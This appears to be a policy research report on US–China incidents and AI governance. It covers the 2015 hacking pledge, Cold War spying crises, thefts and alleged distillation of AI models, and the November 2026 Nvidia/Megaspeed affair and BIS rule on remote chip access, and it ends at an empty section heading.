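FireEye's chart shows the break-ins active in each month, so one that lasted a year presumably counts in twelve months. The monthly numbers cannot all be new break-ins, because a few months like April 2014 would account for all 262.

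The number of break-ins FireEye counted fell by more than 90 per cent in two years, but the fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit. It attributed the change to Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against officials who misused state resources, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. The timing fits the indictments of May 2014 better than the pledge, but it also fits the reforms in China. FireEye could only count the break-ins it detected, so the count would also fall if hackers became better at hiding. Some hackers also moved on to targets in Asia.

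The pledge covered only theft meant to help businesses, which made violations hard to prove. Between August 2015 and March 2016, FireEye saw a group collect data on navigation software from an American technology company, but either a business or an army could use that data. A promise not to steal AI model weights for commercial purposes would have the same weakness, since the same model can have both commercial and military uses.

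NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* reported that in June 2016 a senior US official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying with its 2015 pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what it had agreed to. The next month, the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking companies through the firms that managed those companies' computer systems. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this violated the pledge, which China denied. The two countries were in a trade war by then, and Washington had cited Chinese hacking to justify its tariffs, so it had an interest in making these accusations. If the pledge did restrain China, the effect probably did not last much more than two or three years.

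### Two spying incidents that stopped talks

The test ban negotiators came close to a deal three years before the treaty. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on a ban that would exempt small underground tests, which the three powers would suspend separately. Their leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of that suspension, possibly at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Burr and Montford judge that this ended any chance of agreement in Paris, although lower-level talks in Geneva went on.

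The United States claimed that the plane was studying the weather, until Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. At the Paris summit he demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the talks collapsed. The incident must also have made the dispute over inspections harder to resolve, since the Soviets already suspected that inspectors would be spies.

In February 2023 Americans watched a Chinese balloon drift across their country. The US government called it a surveillance balloon, and China called it a weather airship that had blown off course. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing on 3 February, the day after the news broke. A US fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, and China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for discussing incidents will not help much if one side refuses to answer.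 The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States, so secrets gained by China cannot explain why the visit was postponed.

Earlier U-2 and balloon flights had not stopped any summit or visit. U-2s had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, and Soviet radar had tracked them, yet Khrushchev toured the United States in 1959. US officials said that Chinese balloons had briefly crossed the country at least four times before, although the military missed some of them at the time. As with the scandals that led to tighter controls, publicity seems to have mattered more than the spying.

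The balloon incident did much less lasting damage. Blinken went to Beijing in June 2023, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed to restart military talks and begin talks on AI. The visit it postponed was not about to produce a treaty. The incident shows that a spying scandal can delay contact between governments, but only the U-2 case suggests that such a scandal can wreck an agreement.

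### Why some crises helped and others did not

| Case | Who was in danger | Earlier draft or proposal | Ability to check | Leaders' room to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Both sides | Yes | Not needed | Wide, as neither gave anything up |
| Test ban, 1963 | Both sides | Yes | Good above ground, disputed below | Narrow, as Kennedy needed the military and the Senate |
| Nuclear suppliers, 1975 | All the suppliers | Proposal for talks | Left mostly to each member | Narrow in France |
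| Accident conventions, 1986 | Many countries | Yes | Partial, as neighbours can measure radiation | Wide, as the public wanted action |
| Hacking pledge, 2015 | Mainly US companies | Long-standing US demand | Poor | Fairly wide, as Xi could deny past theft |
| Paris summit, 1960 | Soviet Union | Yes | Disputed | Narrow after public accusations |
| Blinken visit, 2023 | United States | None near signature | Not at issue | Narrow once the balloon was in the news |

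The test ban is the most useful comparison, because in both 1960 and 1963 the two sides had a draft and disagreed about inspections. The U-2 flight in 1960 was an offence by one government against the other, while the missile crisis in 1962 frightened both. By 1963 Kennedy had also replaced Eisenhower, and the negotiators dropped the part of the ban that needed inspections. The shared danger may explain why the two sides agreed in 1963 and not in 1960, but two cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

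A ready draft seems to make agreement faster once both sides want it. The accident conventions took five months, while the suppliers, who had little more than a proposal for talks, needed about 18 months to finish voluntary guidelines. The scale of an accident also matters. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to no international convention, probably because it released little radiation and threatened no other country.

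A theft of American model weights would resemble the U-2 and the hacking cases more than Chernobyl, because one government would have wronged the other. In 2015 the United States did get a promise from China, but it had a credible threat to trade for it, and the promise covered only commercial theft. A pledge not to steal models is therefore more likely after such a theft than a joint limit on training them, which would require Washington to give up something of its own while it was angry with Beijing.

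### Whether nuclear history is a guide to AI

Most of these agreements concern nuclear technology, and some researchers doubt that it is a useful comparison. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023) that inspectors can track and measure nuclear materials, while AI is much harder to define and contain. But the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are also physical objects. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker expects that governments could make checks on AI about as manageable as those in nuclear arms control if they prepared in advance. Checks on chips would work better for large training runs than for stolen or distilled models, which can run on far fewer chips.

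In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so attempts to stop it from spreading would be hard to enforce. This is a serious problem for any agreement modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but much less so for a hotline or a duty to report accidents, because neither depends on restricting knowledge.

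The superpowers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere even though the danger from testing had been in dispute for years. The US Atomic Energy Commission had denied that fallout harmed people's health, even as its own studies raised questions. This history weakens another objection sceptics can raise, that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas nobody doubted what a nuclear bomb could do.

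A more serious difference is that AI companies depend on training better models, whereas no company depended on atmospheric nuclear tests for its income. Nuclear power was a business too, and the governments that met after Chernobyl hoped that the conventions would restore public confidence in it. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that its members were in no mood to dismantle the industry. AI companies might likewise support a duty to report accidents in order to restore public confidence, but still oppose a cap on training.

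AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The test ban took almost five years to negotiate, and Chinese models are only six to eight months behind American ones. An AI treaty that took as long would cover models no longer in use. Baker proposes building an incomplete system of checks early, so that governments can quickly close its gaps when they have the political will.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, examines the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. It finds that radical proposals can attract broad support, but that some of this support may be fragile or cynical. In June 1946, four months after news of the Canadian spy ring broke, the United States offered to hand its atomic programme to an international agency. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs,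 but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. With a training limit, the United States would similarly have to decide whether to slow down before it could check what China was doing, and China would have to decide whether to let inspectors in before the United States had slowed down.

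## Copied and stolen models since 2023, and Washington's response

No publicly known incident since 2023 is a confirmed Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights. Washington has instead reacted to lesser losses. An engineer took Google's designs for AI data centres, Chinese companies allegedly distilled American models on a large scale, and intruders accessed unfinished models belonging to customers of an American hosting company. The US government has responded mostly with accusations, advice to companies and narrow sanctions. It never enforced the one rule it wrote to control the export of model weights.

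### Known losses of weights

Reuters wrote on 1 October 2026 that there were few known cases of stolen model weights. The table lists the relevant ones, along with related incidents in which outsiders got something other than weights.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | How well established | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Confirmed leak | None known |
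| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of designs | Confirmed break-in | None known |
| OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing | Failed attempt, reported by OpenAI | Suspected |
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips and data centres | Conviction, under appeal | Chinese start-ups, but no proven intent to help the government |
| Distillation since late 2024 | Models' answers and reasoning | Allegation by US companies and agencies | Six Chinese companies named |
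| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Some customers' incomplete weights | Confirmed by the company | Attackers unidentified |

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone leaked the weights on a public forum without having to break in. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had weighed the risks. In July Meta released the next version for anyone to download, so it evidently did not consider the leak a disaster.

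Also in early 2023, a hacker entered an internal forum at OpenAI and took details of the company's designs. According to The New York Times, which disclosed the break-in in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, then still at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep Chinese spies out. The list of known thefts is probably incomplete, because a company may keep a theft quiet, as OpenAI did for about 15 months after telling staff, or never notice it.

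The clearest loss of weights since Reuters' article was at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company discovered a break-in on 6 October and at first saw no sign that anyone had reached customers' models. Intruders got in again on 24 October. By 10 November the company had acknowledged that the intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the company lost tens of thousands of files in the second break-in.

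Fireworks AI believes the attackers wanted money and says the evidence points to criminals who run AI models at other people's expense, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. A customer's half-finished model would also be of little use to a rival government. But the breach is a warning that weights can leak from a hosting company as well as from the laboratory that trained them.

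### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft was of know-how from Google by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and copied confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, reports differ on the number of files because prosecutors first alleged more than 500 and later more than 1,000, and their evidence covered over 2,000 pages.

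The files described AI chips and a network card that Google had designed, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they included no models. They would have helped a company build a data centre for training models, though the company would still have needed advanced chips to put in it.

While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Later that year he applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government.

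A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Economic espionage, the more serious crime, requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had this knowledge or intention between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding's application to the talent programme could not easily supply that evidence, because he applied months after he had copied the files.

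On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort", but the sentence was still modest for someone who hoped to build a company on Google's designs.

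Ding's case shows how hard it would be to blame a government for an insider's theft of model weights. Prosecutors had the files, the start-up's documents and the talent application, but could not prove in court that Ding meant to help Beijing. Officials who wanted to retaliate against China after such a theft might have to act on intelligence that would not be enough to prove its involvement in court.

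### The accusations of distillation

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. It banned accounts and investigated whether DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood cited as evidence that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because many of ChatGPT's answers are on the web, and a model trained on web pages can learn the name from them. DeepSeek's researchers offered a similar explanation in September 2025, when Nature published their paper on R1. They denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but accepted that their web data might contain text written by other models.

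In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Mahmood estimated that DeepSeek's original campaign had used a few accounts to produce a few thousand samples. If both figures are right, the practice had grown greatly. But only Anthropic can see its account records, so outsiders cannot check its count or its reasons for linking an account to a particular company.

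In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In early September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the most detailed official accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

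The agencies presented the copying as a fact, but wrote that it happened "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Knowing about the campaigns is also a much weaker charge than ordering or paying for them.

The agencies listed the skills each company had copied and the models it had copied them from. They claimed that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot AI would have had only weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its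 models to reason step by step.

Some of these details cannot be right as written. The agencies claimed that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before the releases of GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The agencies also mentioned that MiniMax's programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in their daily work, which is not distillation. These mistakes do not disprove the main charge, but they are a reason to be careful with the details about particular models.

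### How much of China's progress distillation explains

DeepSeek's technical report says V3's main round of training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If a company collected 10 billion tokens of answers from American models for distillation, they would amount to less than 0.1 per cent of that. They could not replace the main training, which gives a model its general knowledge and uses most of the compute. They could matter much more in the later stage, when developers use a far smaller set of worked examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. Developers teach most of the skills on the agencies' lists at that stage.

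The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's report did say that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research or experiments. Buying another model's answers for distillation would have added little to the total. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for answers from its mid-priced Claude models in 2025, so 10 billion tokens would have cost about $150,000, less than 3 per cent of the published figure. The buyer saves more by not having to do the research that made the answers good.

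The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the copying laboratory gains. DeepSeek made less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet in May 2026 CAISI judged its V4 model to be only about eight months behind the best American ones. Perhaps a few well-chosen answers help a lot, or DeepSeek relied more on other companies' models, or its progress owed little to distillation. The counts are consistent with all three explanations. Just Security points out that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill copied, the design of the new model and how well the laboratory can use the data.

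Distillation is also common in the United States. Moon notes that Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained on the output of OpenAI's models. This has not put xAI ahead of OpenAI, and if distillation were enough to produce a frontier model, many more companies would have one. Caixin Global (2026) describes American technology companies as divided over the issue, and CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own training data.

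There is good public evidence that distillation helped Chinese companies catch up faster in reasoning and coding, but not that it is the core of Chinese AI development. The best test of how much it helped would be whether Chinese models fall further behind when American companies block it, though a chip shortage could also widen the gap.

Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model may keep much of the original's ability but have weaker restrictions on harmful use. Beijing has some reason to worry about this risk too, so it might be a better subject for talks than American companies' lost revenue.

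### What Washington did, and whether the incidents caused it

The American rule that dealt most directly with model weights came before all the accusations of distillation. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it later formally repealed.

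DeepSeek released R1 five days after the rule's publication, so the rule cannot have been a response to R1. Despite the alarm over R1, the Commerce Department dropped the rule's weight controls along with its unpopular limits on chip sales to much of the world. The weight controls did not cover distillation, and they would have done little to prevent theft because they relied on people applying for licences.

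R1 prompted proposals in Congress. Nine days after its release, Senator Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, and his announcement cited DeepSeek. This suggests that R1 at least gave him an occasion to introduce it. But a ban on nearly all AI trade is only loosely related to the accusation of copied answers, and Hawley had long wanted a tougher policy on China. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

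The accusations very probably prompted the White House memo of April 2026, which came two months after Anthropic published its figures and a week after the House committee's hearing. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* lists the memo's four measures. The government would warn American companies about distillation campaigns, let them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. The last measure could lead to sanctions, but the memo did not commit the government to any.

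OpenAI's accusation in January 2025 had led to no comparable response, even though Sacks, then at the White House, said within days that there was substantial evidence for it. A year later the administration approved sales of the H200 to China. By April 2026, more companies were complaining, Anthropic had quantified the problem, and China had made progress in closing the gap, which WYSU (2026), a public radio station, connected with the memo. A company's complaint was evidently not enough by itself, but any of these changes could explain why the government acted then and not earlier.

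Diplomacy may have kept the response mild. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came shortly before a trip to Beijing on which President Trump was expected to seek economic concessions. Sanctions on China's best-known AI companies would have made those concessions harder to get. The September advisory was not binding either. It recommended that American companies detect suspicious use, make their models' answers less useful to suspected copiers and share information with each other. Letters to the laboratories from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also have no legal force.

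Existing law is another reason for the weak response. The agencies accused the Chinese companies of violating terms of use, which is normally a matter for a contract lawsuit, and a judgment against a company in Beijing or Hangzhou would be hard to enforce. Copyright offers little help, because a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work without a human author cannot be copyrighted. Prosecutors would have to show that distillation also involved fraud, hacking or trade secret theft to punish it as a crime, unless Congress passed a new law.

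Ding's theft fitted existing law much better. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department imposed the sanctions and that Ding's own company was among the targets. The sanctions were clearly a response to the theft, since the government cited it and punished only businesses connected with it. Washington did not need new powers, because a January 2023 law already authorized sanctions for serious trade-secret theft.

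Those sanctions came about seven weeks after Ding's sentence and two and a half years after prosecutors first charged him. By then, the judge had ruled that the evidence of intent to help the Chinese government was too weak. Officials can impose sanctions without proving such intent to a jury, so sanctions are easier to use than an espionage charge. But start-ups like Zhisuan matter far less to China than Alibaba or DeepSeek, and punishing such start-ups risks little retaliation.

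After the LLaMA leak in 2023, the most visible reaction in Washington was the two senators' letter, even though anyone in China could download the weights. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI led to no new rule after it became public in 2024. Officials had no Chinese culprit to accuse in either case. This suggests that Washington reacts more to who took something than to what they took, although models were also weaker in 2023 and fewer politicians cared about them.

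The United States and China still agreed on their incident channel less than three weeks after the three agencies named the six companies in September 2026. By contrast, the U-2 affair wrecked a summit in 1960, and the Chinese balloon delayed a visit in 2023. One likely reason for the difference is that the agencies accused companies of copying and claimed only that Beijing probably knew, so the two presidents could meet without either having to admit or forgive anything.

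## Chip diversion and the Nvidia affair of November 2026

Washington reacted more strongly to a scandal about chips than it had to the accusations of distillation. On 29 October 2026 the press linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. By 23 November the US government had restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies and blacklisted a major Nvidia customer. By early December congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put chip controls into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. But officials and lawmakers had been working on most of these measures before the scandal, so it is unclear how far it changed their timing, severity or chances of adoption.

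### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted Chinese purchases of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the 2023 rule also stopped exporters from sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

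In December 2025, seven months after dropping Biden's wider limits on chip sales, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

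None of these chips had shipped by May. In August Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government was itself restricting some H200 purchases (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*). In November the company stopped shipping the H200 to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren later accused Nvidia of selling nearly a million advanced chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her figure is close to the number of chips approved, but the licensing records do not show that China received them. She may have been counting older models.

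### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China, which would be a crime even if the rentals were legal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
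| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times reports the spying allegation |
| 8 November | Jensen Huang admits an affair, and Nvidia's board opens an investigation |
| 12 November | He resigns |
| 16 November | BIS releases a rule on remote access to chips |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates him, and the Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed |
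| 1–3 December | House and Senate committees question him and Nvidia's general counsel |

The Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* notes that nobody has publicly proved it. Reuters could not reach her for comment. Jensen Huang testified that his relationship with her lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. It therefore overlapped with the investigation and with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to her company. He said he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her sensitive information.

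Jensen Huang's account of chip diversion changed over time. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators later read that statement back to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On 1 December 2026 he told House members that some chips had reached China, though not necessarily Nvidia's, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He still denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

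Questions about the government's conduct also remain unanswered. The Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the department for acting late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

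Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned. On 17 November its board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it changed its mind within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

The hearings did not settle whether anyone at Nvidia had broken the law. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness". KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers told reporters Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contradicted him. Teter said that Alice Huang had asked for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, a request her former partner had not mentioned the day before. The clearest outcome was more investigation. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena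 for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, have promised their own inquiries.

### The rule of 16 November

The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The limit also covers access by companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and by foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. BIS will decide on applications case by case, so large rentals are still possible. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

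Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. They must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether a Chinese person or company owns or controls any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

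Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS considers these countries more likely than most to be used for diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The same rule completed the repeal of Biden's unenforced controls on model weights.

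BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It says that year's rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought a data centre's capacity or was a remote user accounting for more than half of its use. This surprised many lawyers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. If BIS is right, the rental of about 300 servers in Malaysia in 2025 may have broken the law after all. At eight chips per server, the rental would also cover about 2,400 chips, more than three times the new limit.

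### What the limit allows

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data centre therefore goes over the limit with its 758th H100, or with its 223rd B300, a newer chip rated at 54,000.

Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training because they have to wait for data. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its peak, then 750 of them do 3 × 10¹⁷. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by that speed gives the time the run would take.

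| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A modest run | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, by Epoch's estimate | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 162 days |
| Grok 3, by Epoch's estimate | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 37 years |
| A larger frontier run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, could at best halve the training times. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute to train something like Moonshot AI's best model of late 2025, but it can't train a frontier model this way. It can also do smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning models, running experiments and training on distilled answers.

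A company could rent 750 chips in each of several data centres and stay within the limit if the data centres are not linked. Ten such data centres would be useful for separate experiments. But for a single large training run they would have to share the work, and BIS counts data centres that share work over a digital link as one.

The larger gap in the new licence requirement is within the United States. The requirement applies to exported chips, and The National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. As written, the rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting thousands of chips in Texas.

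The limit is also small compared with the H200 licences. Before restricting the rental of a few hundred chips in Malaysia, the administration had approved the sale of 150,000 H200s to Tencent, about 200 times as many chips as the remote-access rule allows. If each were about as fast as an H100, Tencent's chips could together complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

### Whether the scandal caused the rule

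The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned, but work on it had started much earlier. Another article in The National Law Review (2026) and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, both call it "long-awaited". According to The Standard, Nvidia said in July, three months before the first report about Alice Huang, that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". Officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages of technical rules in the 18 days after the first report about her.

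The rule fits Megaspeed's business closely, since it places restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies and adds licence requirements for Singapore and Malaysia. But those countries had been leading importers of AI chips for years, so officials had reason to choose them even without the scandal. The rule has much less to do with espionage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives advances in cloud computing as the reason and does not mention Megaspeed or Nvidia. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

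The Commerce Department's use of an interim final rule is weaker evidence of haste than it looks, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly writes chip controls this way. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the department as "rushing" and notes that it used this type of rule, which takes effect before the public can comment and which agencies often keep for emergencies. But BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) were also interim final rules.

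There is better evidence that the scandal affected when the rule was issued. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The Commerce Department seems to have been the reluctant one. The scandal put Lutnick on the defensive over Megaspeed, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, publicly criticised him the week before the rule came out. This would have made it harder for Lutnick to keep resisting.

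The diplomatic timing supports this explanation. Trump left for Asia the day the rule was released, to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, where Bessent says the affair did not come up. Diplomacy may have softened the response to distillation in April, but this time the administration went ahead despite a fragile trade truce. Besides the scandal, the administration faced pressure from Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress and were promising to investigate chip sales. The scandal most likely brought forward a rule that already existed in draft. It may also have made the rule stricter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) found some of the rule's provisions unexpected, but nobody outside the government has compared the final text with the July version.

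There is a stronger case that the Times story affected the blacklisting of Megaspeed. Officials had been investigating the company since 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. But only 25 days after the Times story, the Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Publicity probably made further delay too embarrassing, as it seems to have done in the scandals of 1987 and 1998, though investigators may instead have found new evidence.

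### Nvidia's shift on tracking

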